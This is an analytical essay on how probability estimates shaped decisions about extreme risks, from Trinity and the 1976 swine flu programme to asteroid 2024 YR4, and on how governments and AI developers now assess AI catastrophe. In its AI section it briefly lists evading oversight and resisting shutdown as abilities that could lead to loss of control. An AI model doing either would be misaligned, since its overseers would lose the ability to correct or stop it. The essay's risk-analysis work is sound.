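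Bethe's certainty may also partly reflect hindsight. According to Time, he told a Senate committee after the war that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", which a senator could have taken to mean one in a thousand or one in a trillion. Daniel Ellsberg wrote, in a passage quoted by Future and Cosmos (2018), that Enrico Fermi had not accepted Bethe's assurance that ignition was impossible. Fermi also offered bets on ignition just before the test, though colleagues took this as a joke. Wellerstein thinks Ellsberg overstates the scientists' fears, but he also thinks Bethe had grown tired of the subject and probably played them down.

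Teller recalled that Compton treated the danger as one of the main arguments for setting up a separate laboratory, and it prompted several physicists to do calculations they might otherwise have skipped. The President apparently never heard about it, but Hitler heard about a similar danger. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, wrote in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg would not say for certain that a nuclear reaction could be kept under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted". That warning included no probability, and Germany gave up on the bomb mainly for practical reasons.

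Later work proved the physicists right. A group under Gregory Breit repeated the analysis in 1951, and measurements with an accelerator built at Oak Ridge showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain.

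Ord still doubts that the Manhattan Project managed the risk well, because secrecy prevented outside review and scientists who wanted the bomb had a motive to find it safe. He thinks they should have demanded less than a 1% chance of a major error, and cites as a warning the 1954 bomb test, in which scientists neglected a lithium reaction. Rival teams could have helped check the calculations even in secret, and he recommends them for other safety calculations too.

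Bethe's enormous margins are a partial answer, since an error of a factor of two or three would hardly matter. But they might not help if the physicists had overlooked a reaction altogether. The physicist Percy Bridgman raised this sort of worry in 1946, before a planned underwater test. He warned in a letter that nobody has the imagination to foresee what will happen "when we push far into new territory". Officials passed the letter to General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, but Wellerstein found no clear sign that it changed anything.

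### The swine flu programme of 1976

In early 1976 flu killed a recruit at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Tests there found a virus related to the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about half a million Americans. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reconstructed what followed in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a study commissioned by the next administration's health secretary.

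The government's vaccine advisers met in March. None thought they could rule out a pandemic, and none publicly estimated its probability. When Neustadt and Fineberg later asked what the experts had privately believed, their answers ranged from about 2% to about 20%. By then everyone knew that the pandemic had never come, so the experts may have remembered being more doubtful than they were.

The danger seemed to grow as the warning reached more senior officials. David Sencer, who directed the Center for Disease Control, wrote in a memo that there was a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu the following winter. The health secretary, David Mathews, then told the White House budget director that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". If a pandemic would have killed a million people, and the chance of one was between 2% and 20%, the expected number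 of deaths was between 20,000 and 200,000. Mathews had presented a possibility as a forecast, which overstated the expected deaths by a factor of 5 to 50.

President Ford tried to find out whether the experts disagreed. On 24 March he met a group that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the developers of the two polio vaccines. He asked for a show of hands in favour of vaccinating the country, and every hand went up. He offered to see anyone with doubts in private, but nobody came. He then announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135 million for it.

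A show of hands is a poor way to learn about probabilities. People who put the chance of a pandemic at 2% and people who put it at 20% could both honestly raise a hand, since both might favour making the vaccine. The vaccine was probably worth making at either figure. If a pandemic would have killed half a million people and the vaccine would have saved half of them, a 2% chance meant 5,000 lives saved in expectation, at a cost of $27,000 each.

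The odds mattered more for the choice of whether to inject the vaccine, which Ford's advisers had combined with the choice of whether to make it. The government could have made the vaccine in the spring and waited until the autumn to decide whether to use it. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the advisory committee, had favoured caution about vaccinating people and wanted to know what evidence should move the government from storing the vaccine to using it. Neustadt and the historian Ernest May later turned this into a general test, "Alexander's question": what new information, arriving by what date, would change the decision?

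Such information was on its way, because the Southern Hemisphere's flu season comes in the northern summer. Suppose an adviser had put the chance of a pandemic at 10% in March, and thought that if one was coming there was an 80% chance of seeing outbreaks somewhere by October. Once October arrived without any, her estimate should have been

0.10 × 0.20 / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) = 2.2%.

(These figures are invented.) The summer did pass without an epidemic, but the programme had no agreed point at which anyone would reconsider. Its defenders argued for going ahead anyway because flu could spread faster than health workers could give out a stored vaccine.

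Vaccination began in October and reached over 40 million people. In December the government suspended it after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. There was roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. No pandemic came, and many people concluded that the experts had been wrong. But the outcome is weak evidence about whose odds were better, because it was only about 1.2 times as likely if the chance of a pandemic was 2% as if it was 20%.

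### The raid on bin Laden's compound

Unlike Ford, who heard no percentages, President Obama heard so many in 2011 that he did not know what to do with them. Besides the 95% and 60% from within the CIA, Mark Bowden's *The Finish* (2012) reports that most of the officials involved were around 80% and a few were as low as 40% or 30%. Michael Leiter, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center and had arranged a sceptical review of the evidence, told Obama that even 40% was far better than anything they had had in ten years.

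Obama answered that the odds were 50–50 and that he couldn't base his decision on any greater certainty. He told Bowden afterwards that he had been getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and little useful information. In a television interview soon after the raid, he gave the odds as 55 to 45.

Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser criticised this response in a 2015 article on the search for bin Laden. An ideal decision-maker would have combined the estimates, giving more weight to the better-supported ones. A plain average of 95%, 80%, 60% and 40% is about 69%. By calling it a coin toss, Obama ignored some of his advisers' information, much as rounding to two categories made the volunteers' forecasts less accurate.

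Obama ordered the raid believing the odds were about even, so he must have thought it worthwhile at 50%, and an estimate of 69% would probably not have changed his choice. The disagreement among the estimates would have mattered only if his break-even probability had fallen within their range, say at 65%. He never stated such a threshold, but treating the odds as even was a rough way to test whether the raid was worthwhile on a fairly pessimistic view.

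Obama's uncertainty about whether bin Laden was in the compound seems to have affected how he attacked more than whether he did. The military had also offered to bomb the compound, which would have put no American troops at risk. But bombs heavy enough to destroy it might have left no proof of who had been inside, and the less sure Obama was that bin Laden was there, the more he needed that proof.

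Almost everything known about these discussions comes from participants who spoke after the raid had succeeded. Joe Biden, then vice-president, has given different accounts of whether he advised against it. The raid's success did not prove the most confident analyst right, because finding bin Laden was only about 1.6 times as likely under an estimate of 95% as under one of 60%.

### The asteroid 2024 YR4

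A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid YR4 on 27 December 2024. Astronomers soon found that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. They estimated from its brightness that it was 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. NASA published each new estimate of the chance of an impact as observations came in.

| Date in 2025 | NASA's probability of impact |
|---|---|
| Late January | Just over 1% |
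| 7 February | 2.3% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 24 February | 0.004% |

A good estimate often rises like this before it falls to zero, though to someone following the news it may have looked as if the astronomers had grown more worried and then admitted a mistake. Suppose the asteroid will cross the Earth's path somewhere along a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth covers about 13,000 kilometres of the line, so the chance of a hit is 1.3%. Better measurements then rule out half of the line. If the Earth lies in the remaining half, the chance doubles to 2.6%, and if it doesn't, the chance drops to zero. These results are equally likely beforehand, so their average is still 1.3%. The estimate can therefore rise several times before it falls to zero, as it eventually will for about 99 in 100 such asteroids.

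Astronomers use two scales to describe such threats. The Torino scale, meant for the public, runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of an impact with its energy. Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction, and level 4 means at least a 1% chance of regional devastation. Levels 8 to 10 are for collisions that are certain to happen, and only a level 10 impact might threaten civilisation. YR4 reached level 3 in late January and was back at 0 by 24 February. Only the asteroid Apophis has gone above level 3, briefly reaching level 4 in 2004.

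The Palermo scale, meant for specialists, compares an asteroid with the background risk, which is the chance that some other object of at least the same energy will hit first. If *P* is the probability of impact, *T* the number of years until it and *f* the yearly frequency of impacts at least as energetic, the rating is

log₁₀ (*P* / (*f* × *T*)).

Astronomers estimate *f* as 0.03 × *E*^(−0.8), where *E* is the energy in megatons of TNT. For YR4, *E* was about 8 megatons, so *f* was about 0.0057, or about one impact every 175 years. At the peak, *P* was 0.031 and *T* was 7.8 years, so the ratio was about 0.7 and the rating about −0.2. Even then, YR4 was slightly less likely to hit the Earth by 2032 than an unknown object of similar or greater energy. The 3.1% probability looked frightening partly because nobody publishes daily updates on the background risk.

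Neither scale specifies what a government should do, but two international groups set up on the recommendation of the United Nations had agreed years before on thresholds for action. The International Asteroid Warning Network issues a warning when an object more than 10 metres across has over a 1% chance of impact. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group starts to consider deflection missions at the same probability if the object is over 50 metres across and could hit within 50 years. Preparations on the ground, such as planning evacuations, begin only above 10%, for objects over 20 metres across that could hit within 20 years.

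When the estimated chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth crossed the 1% threshold, the warning network sent out its notice within days. The mission planners decided that it was too soon to recommend a spacecraft and agreed to reconsider in the spring if the probability was still above 1%. Astronomers obtained urgent time on the James Webb Space Telescope to measure the asteroid's size, since one 90 metres across has about 11 times the mass of one 40 metres across. The estimate never came near 10%, so nobody had to organise an evacuation.

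### What made the asteroid estimate useful

| Decision | What the experts had | What reached the decision-makers | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity, 1945 | Safety margins, and perhaps a rough probability | A warning to Compton, and probably nothing to the President | More calculations, but no known effect on the test |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Private odds of about 2 to 20% | "Strong possibility", then a forecast of a million deaths | The wording helped to win support for the programme |
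| Bin Laden, 2011 | Estimates from about 30 to 95% | The percentages themselves | Probably none on whether to act |
| YR4, 2025 | A calculated probability, revised as data came in | The probability, with a published scale | Triggered a warning, a meeting and telescope time |

The asteroid estimate had three advantages. It came from a model that astronomers had tested on thousands of other orbits, agencies had agreed in advance how to respond to each level of risk, and new observations arrived within days. Removing each advantage in turn gives some idea of how much it contributed.

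If clouds and moonlight had stopped all observations in January, the probability would have stayed a little above 1% until the asteroid's next close approach in 2028. Governments could still have compared the cost of preparing a mission with a 1% chance of losing a city, confident that the probability was neither 0.01% nor 50%.

Without agreed thresholds, the agencies would probably still have pointed telescopes at the asteroid, but they would have wasted time arguing over whether 1% was high enough to act on. They might also have been tempted to choose a threshold to suit the decision they already favoured. That temptation is one reason to be suspicious of a limit of three in a million that the calculation then only just met.

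Losing the tested model would have done the most harm. Without it, an agency can't tell how far a new observation should move the estimate, or whether the risk has crossed 1%, since the estimate may be wrong by a factor of a thousand. An estimate meant to trigger action by itself therefore needs a tested model more than it needs fast data or a threshold, and estimates of existential risk from AI don't have one.

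Probability estimates were of some use in the bin Laden case, even though nobody had tested the analysts' percentages on similar cases, Obama had no agreed threshold for acting, and the CIA had run out of ways to learn more. Obama could still see from the estimates that even the sceptics thought there was a substantial chance that bin Laden was in the compound, which was enough if he would have acted at 40%. Estimates can help in this way only when every number in the range would lead to the same choice.

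Agreed thresholds are the easiest of the three to supply when the estimates are poor, because they don't have to be probabilities. In 1976 the government could have stored the vaccine and promised to start vaccinating people after the first confirmed outbreak outside Fort Dix. Officials would have had to agree only on what to watch for, not on whether the chance of a pandemic was 2% or 20%. The plan would have failed if the flu had spread faster than they could respond. A threshold would also have been no help at Trinity, where the first sign of trouble would have been the catastrophe itself. For that kind of danger, people have to rely on the argument they have before they act and on whoever they have allowed to check it.

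## How governments and AI developers assess extreme risks now

The agencies that tracked asteroid YR4 had agreed in advance what to do if its chance of hitting Earth passed 1%. Governments have no comparable public rule for the chance of human extinction. Britain and the United States use probabilities for pandemics and volcanic eruptions, but their main public assessments give none for an existential catastrophe from AI. AI developers mostly test what their systems can do and describe the remaining danger in words.

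### Britain's National Risk Register

In July 2026 the UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026*, the public version of its assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. For each of the 95 risks, officials describe a reasonable worst case, which leaves out highly unlikely extremes, and estimate the chance that it will happen within five years. For deliberate attacks they use two years, because malicious threats change faster.

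UK departments express the likelihood of a risk as a percentage and then convert it into a score from 1 to 5, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes an earlier edition of the National Risk Register. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), from the UK government, gives the five bands as under 0.2%, 0.2 to 1%, 1 to 5%, 5 to 25%, and over 25%. A pandemic that makes up to half the population ill is in the 5 to 25% band. This roughly matches past experience. If pandemics as bad as Covid-19 happen once a century, the chance of one within five years is about 4.9%.

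The bands are much less useful for existential risk. The table converts some estimates from earlier sections to five-year figures, assuming each risk is spread evenly over its period.

| Estimate | Chance in five years | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe from AI | 0.53% | 0.2–1% |
| AI experts, extinction from AI | Just under 0.2% | Under 0.2% |
| Ord, existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic | 0.17% | Under 0.2% |
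| Superforecasters, extinction from AI | 0.02% | Under 0.2% |
| Ord, existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet | 0.000005% | Under 0.2% |

The most likely risk in the lowest band is about 39,000 times as likely as the least likely. The impact score doesn't separate extinction from lesser disasters either, because it stops at 5 ("catastrophic"), the score the government also gives a national power cut. Such coarse scoring is reasonable in a register for emergency planners, who prepare for consequences that many disasters share, such as the loss of essential services. But a minister couldn't use these scores to decide how much to spend on preventing extinction.

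The UK government treats AI's growing effects as a chronic risk rather than placing AI as a whole on this scale. Chronic risks are long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 of them. Officials wrote that the nature of these risks makes "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments less effective", so they used workshops and scenarios instead.

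That makes sense for something like an ageing population, which is already happening, but less sense for a sudden loss of control over an AI system, which may or may not happen. The analysis also includes a planning exercise for organisations. It encourages them to consider improbable ideas but to steer discussions away from utopian or dystopian extremes, because the future will probably be a mixture of good and bad. A business can plan well on that assumption, but it is a poor basis for studying a disaster that matters even if it is unlikely.

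In February 2026 the government received a parliamentary question about whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said that the science department keeps a separate AI risk register that includes such scenarios. He did not promise that the next register would include them, or say whether the department's register gives probabilities.

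The most explicit British statement is in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026. It warns that without government intervention AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms". In one of its five scenarios, "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and systems that don't act as intended pose severe risks. But the office treated the likelihood of each scenario as out of scope, arguing that collecting data or calculating probabilities cannot resolve uncertainty this deep.

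Officials can use the scenarios to find out whether a policy would fail in Take-Off, but not to decide whether to pay for a policy that helps only in Take-Off, because that depends partly on how likely Take-Off is. The office did make rough judgements of likelihood, without stating them as numbers, when it rejected some futures as implausible. For the original set of scenarios in 2023, it chose five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. Officials removed those they found implausible or incoherent, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative.

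### What American assessments put numbers on

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which the US Congress passed in 2022, requires the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The Act defines existential risk to cover only outcomes that result in human extinction, as quoted in *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024). Ord's estimates also include permanent dystopia, which this definition would exclude.

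The department commissioned the assessment from a research centre that RAND runs. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, gave figures for some hazards and declined to for others. (This is Anu Narayanan, not the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan.)

| Hazard | What the RAND team wrote about its likelihood |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km across | One every 10 million years or so |
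| Supervolcano | One supereruption every 15,000 years or so |
| Global warming of over 4°C | Less than 1% |
| Nuclear war this century | Other people's estimates run from negligible to over 80% |
| Pandemic | Natural pandemics will become more common, but there is little evidence on accidental or engineered ones |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" |

Even the firm figures give the probability of the hazard, not of extinction. One supereruption every 15,000 years is about a 0.7% chance per century. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from a supervolcano at 1 in 10,000 per century, so if both figures are right, only about one supereruption in 67 would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The RAND team did not estimate that fraction. They had low confidence in anyone's understanding of how a catastrophe leads to collapse or extinction, and they warned readers not to mistake low confidence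 for low probability.

Willis and colleagues gave two reasons for not concentrating on probabilities. The evidence for several hazards is so thin that they would have little confidence in any estimate, including one from a structured survey of experts. They also thought that comparing the hazards mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal", because the evidence about eruptions is so different from the evidence about AI. They preferred to trace how each catastrophe might unfold and look for points where people could intervene.

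The first reason is strong, but the second is less convincing. A government with a limited budget has to compare hazards. The RAND team's alternative was a chart that plots the quality of the evidence about each hazard against the area it would affect. This can show where research is lacking, but not where money would do the most good. The team also concluded that overall global catastrophic risk has been increasing, which is itself a judgement about probabilities and consequences. They listed a pause in AI development among the measures a government could consider, but didn't say how likely a catastrophe would have to be to justify one.

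American work on the risk of nuclear war has been similarly cautious. Martin Hellman estimated the risk by multiplying four probabilities, and he proposed that several prestigious scientific bodies estimate how often to expect nuclear deterrence to fail. According to an article from the research laboratory Johns Hopkins APL, his proposal eventually led Congress to order a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine.

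The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) reviews the methods but does not produce an estimate. It concludes that the past offers little direct evidence about the probability of nuclear war. It also calls the policy relevance of an overall risk analysis "unclear", because the uncertainties are so large and leaders differ in how much risk they will accept.

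The committee was more hopeful about narrower questions, such as how often inspectors should visit a nuclear facility, or how likely a border detector is to register a given level of radiation. Officials can test the detector by driving a radioactive source past it a thousand times. They can then compare the cost of a better detector with the number of extra smugglers it would catch, without knowing the probability of nuclear war.

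A follow-up report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), drew on seven months of classified meetings. It listed the methods American officials use to assess the risk of nuclear war, mostly intelligence assessments, war games and attempts to reason through an enemy's choices. The list isn't exhaustive, so some agency may have a secret estimate of its probability. The committee advised analysts to start by identifying the decision their work could inform, and Baum makes a similar point about existential risk.

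### What AI developers measure instead

A company can test whether its AI model helps people write a computer virus, but it can't run an experiment to measure the probability of extinction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) explains that some capabilities are precursors to risk, so the safety frameworks of leading AI companies generally include tests for them. A company might set a capability threshold, deciding, for example, that any model able to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon needs stronger security before release. This resembles the agreed thresholds for asteroids, except that a test result, rather than a probability, triggers the response.

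But a dangerous capability is only one of the things a disaster requires. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model crosses such a threshold and that each person with access has a one-in-a-million chance per year of using it to cause a catastrophe. The yearly risk is 1 in 10,000 if 100 vetted researchers have access and 63% if a million people do, even though the model's test result is the same in both cases.

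Sienicki and Sienicki describe the danger as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them, and concede that neither has an agreed unit of measurement. A capability threshold covers only what the systems can do, and the Government Office for Science expects this to become harder to evaluate as systems become more capable.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models extends this approach. It names four systemic risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies that sign the code divide each risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and decide what level they will accept. The code also asks them to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may express these estimates as a word or a score instead of a percentage.

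In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, independent experts review the evidence on AI risks to inform governments. A law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, lists abilities that could lead to a loss of control, such as evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and resisting shutdown. The experts caution that opinions on how likely this is vary widely, but a minister needs to know how widely. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (updated 2026) notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations, so governments have to decide for themselves what the disagreement means for policy.

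Anthropic gives verbal ratings in its system cards, the reports that it publishes with new models. In 2026 it rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and as "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. If the company used the words consistently, a reader can infer that it considered the newer model riskier, but not how much riskier. Suppose that "very low" covers everything below 1 in 10,000. The risk might have risen from 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 9,000, which hardly matters, or from one in a million to 1 in 1,000, which matters a great deal. (These figures are invented too.)

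The two ratings alone also don't show the reason for the change. A company might raise its rating because a model behaved worse in tests, because the model could do more damage if it misbehaved, or because the company had become less sure that its tests would reveal a problem. These reasons call for different responses. Readers can infer that Anthropic considers a "low" risk acceptable, because it released Opus 5.5, but the ratings don't show how high the risk would have to be for the company to hold a model back.

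Anthropic could tell readers more by printing a numerical range beside each word, as Ho and colleagues recommend for climate reports. It could also say how the two risks compare, for example that the newer model's risk is about three times as high. This comparison could be accurate even if both estimates were poor, because a method that made every figure ten times too low would not change the ratio between them.

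### Attempts to add numbers

Some researchers have tried to estimate the probability of AI disasters that are smaller and nearer than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. Assuming that current trends continue, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm over the next five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 types of AI risk they considered. If British officials accepted those figures and placed AI on the register's scale, its likelihood score would be at least as high as a pandemic's.

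If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of occurring within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be 85%. The risks surely overlap, since a single cyberattack could count under several headings, so the implied total is lower, but how much lower can't be calculated from the separate figures.

The study's definition of catastrophic harm is also very broad, with examples of more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. At $7 million per statistical life, the lowest figure Shulman and Thornley use, $100 billion equals about 14,000 deaths, or one-seventieth of a million. An expert could therefore give a 10% chance of catastrophe while thinking mainly of expensive computer failures. Still, the forecasts cover only five years, so people will be able to compare them with what happened.

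Another proposal is to set a maximum acceptable probability, such as Price's limit of one in 10 million for species-threatening AI. Some researchers want companies to choose a limit first and then work out which capabilities would push the risk above it. The advantage is that a company would have to state how much danger it thinks is acceptable to impose on everyone else, which a capability threshold doesn't require.

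It is difficult to show that a system meets the limit. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below one in 10 million, a tester needs about 30 million independent trials without a failure, and such trials are impossible when the failure is human extinction. A company would have to rely on a theoretical argument instead, and as with the collider safety reports, the chance of a mistake in the argument could easily be far larger than the limit. A company that can't sell its product without a low enough figure also has a strong motive to produce one, as NASA's managers did with the shuttle.

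A limit for each model can also permit a large total risk. Suppose regulators allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per model, and companies release 50 models a year. Over 20 years, companies would release 1,000 models, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 10% if the risks are independent. To cap the total risk, regulators would need a limit for the whole industry and some way to divide it among companies.

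Researchers have also adapted to AI the kind of risk assessment that engineers use for nuclear power stations and spacecraft, with bands for likelihood and severity and a written record of the evidence and assumptions behind each judgement. For misuse by criminals, an analyst can go further and estimate how much AI changes each step of an attack. Here is an invented example for cybercrime:

| | Without AI | With AI |
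|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 300 |
| Attacks by each group per year | 1 | 2 |
| Share of attacks that succeed | 2% | 3% |
| Damage from each successful attack | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $90 million |

In this model, AI makes cybercrime 4.5 times as costly, and the biggest cause is that each group can attack twice as often. A developer could respond by limiting how many tasks one customer can run at once. Investigators can also check several of the model's inputs against police and insurance records and correct the model when it is wrong.

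These models are much less reliable for attacks that could kill billions of people. No records of such attacks exist, so experts have to guess most of the inputs, and their errors multiply. A model of human criminals also leaves out catastrophes that an AI system causes without anyone intending them.

In 2025 Max Tegmark, one of the physicists who corrected the collider safety argument, called on AI companies to calculate, before they build a very advanced system, the probability that they would lose control of it. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton and the limit he is said to have set for the atomic bomb. Tegmark's own estimate is above 90%. He hopes that if several companies reached similar figures, governments would find the political will to agree on safety rules.

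The demand is partly fair, because a company that builds a system it might not be able to control ought to be able to explain why it expects to control it, and a calculation would give outsiders something to criticise. But Bethe could base his calculations on well-tested physics. AI has no comparable theory, so companies would have to choose most of their inputs by judgement. Tegmark could then arrive at 90% and Yann LeCun at 0.01%, and nobody could show which figure was correct. If companies did agree, it might be because they had copied one another or shared an interest in a low figure.

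Publishing the calculation behind a risk estimate would be more useful than publishing the estimate alone. A regulator who learned that a company's 0.1% risk estimate depended on an untested method for shutting down its system would know what to ask the company to test next.

### Whether p(doom) has changed policy

There is no public evidence that a p(doom) estimate determined any law, budget or pause in AI development in 2025 or 2026. The estimates have helped attract attention to the risk, as in Andrew Leigh's lecture to economists, but Leigh didn't use them to work out what a government should spend or forbid.

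Lawmakers have acted on the risk of losing control of AI without settling how likely it is. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) report that California's Senate Bill 53, the EU code and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators have introduced, all address this risk and place obligations on developers. If testing and reporting on dangerous systems costs little enough, legislators with very different estimates of the risk can all support requiring it.

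This absence of evidence is only moderately informative, because laws rarely state the odds that persuaded people to vote for them. A minister who had read that experts gave a 10% chance of disaster might approve more money for AI safety without mentioning the estimate. Some officials who quoted estimates may also have already been worried about AI. To determine whether estimates influenced decisions, a historian would need private memos, or a case in which an official changed a decision because an estimate had changed.

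The public record counts against the strongest claims about the estimates' influence. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that governments will restrict people's freedom because of unreliable probabilities, but there is no clear case of a government doing so. Defenders of the estimates hope that governments will use them to set priorities, but the RAND team, which had a legal mandate to assess existential risk, chose not to give a probability for AI.
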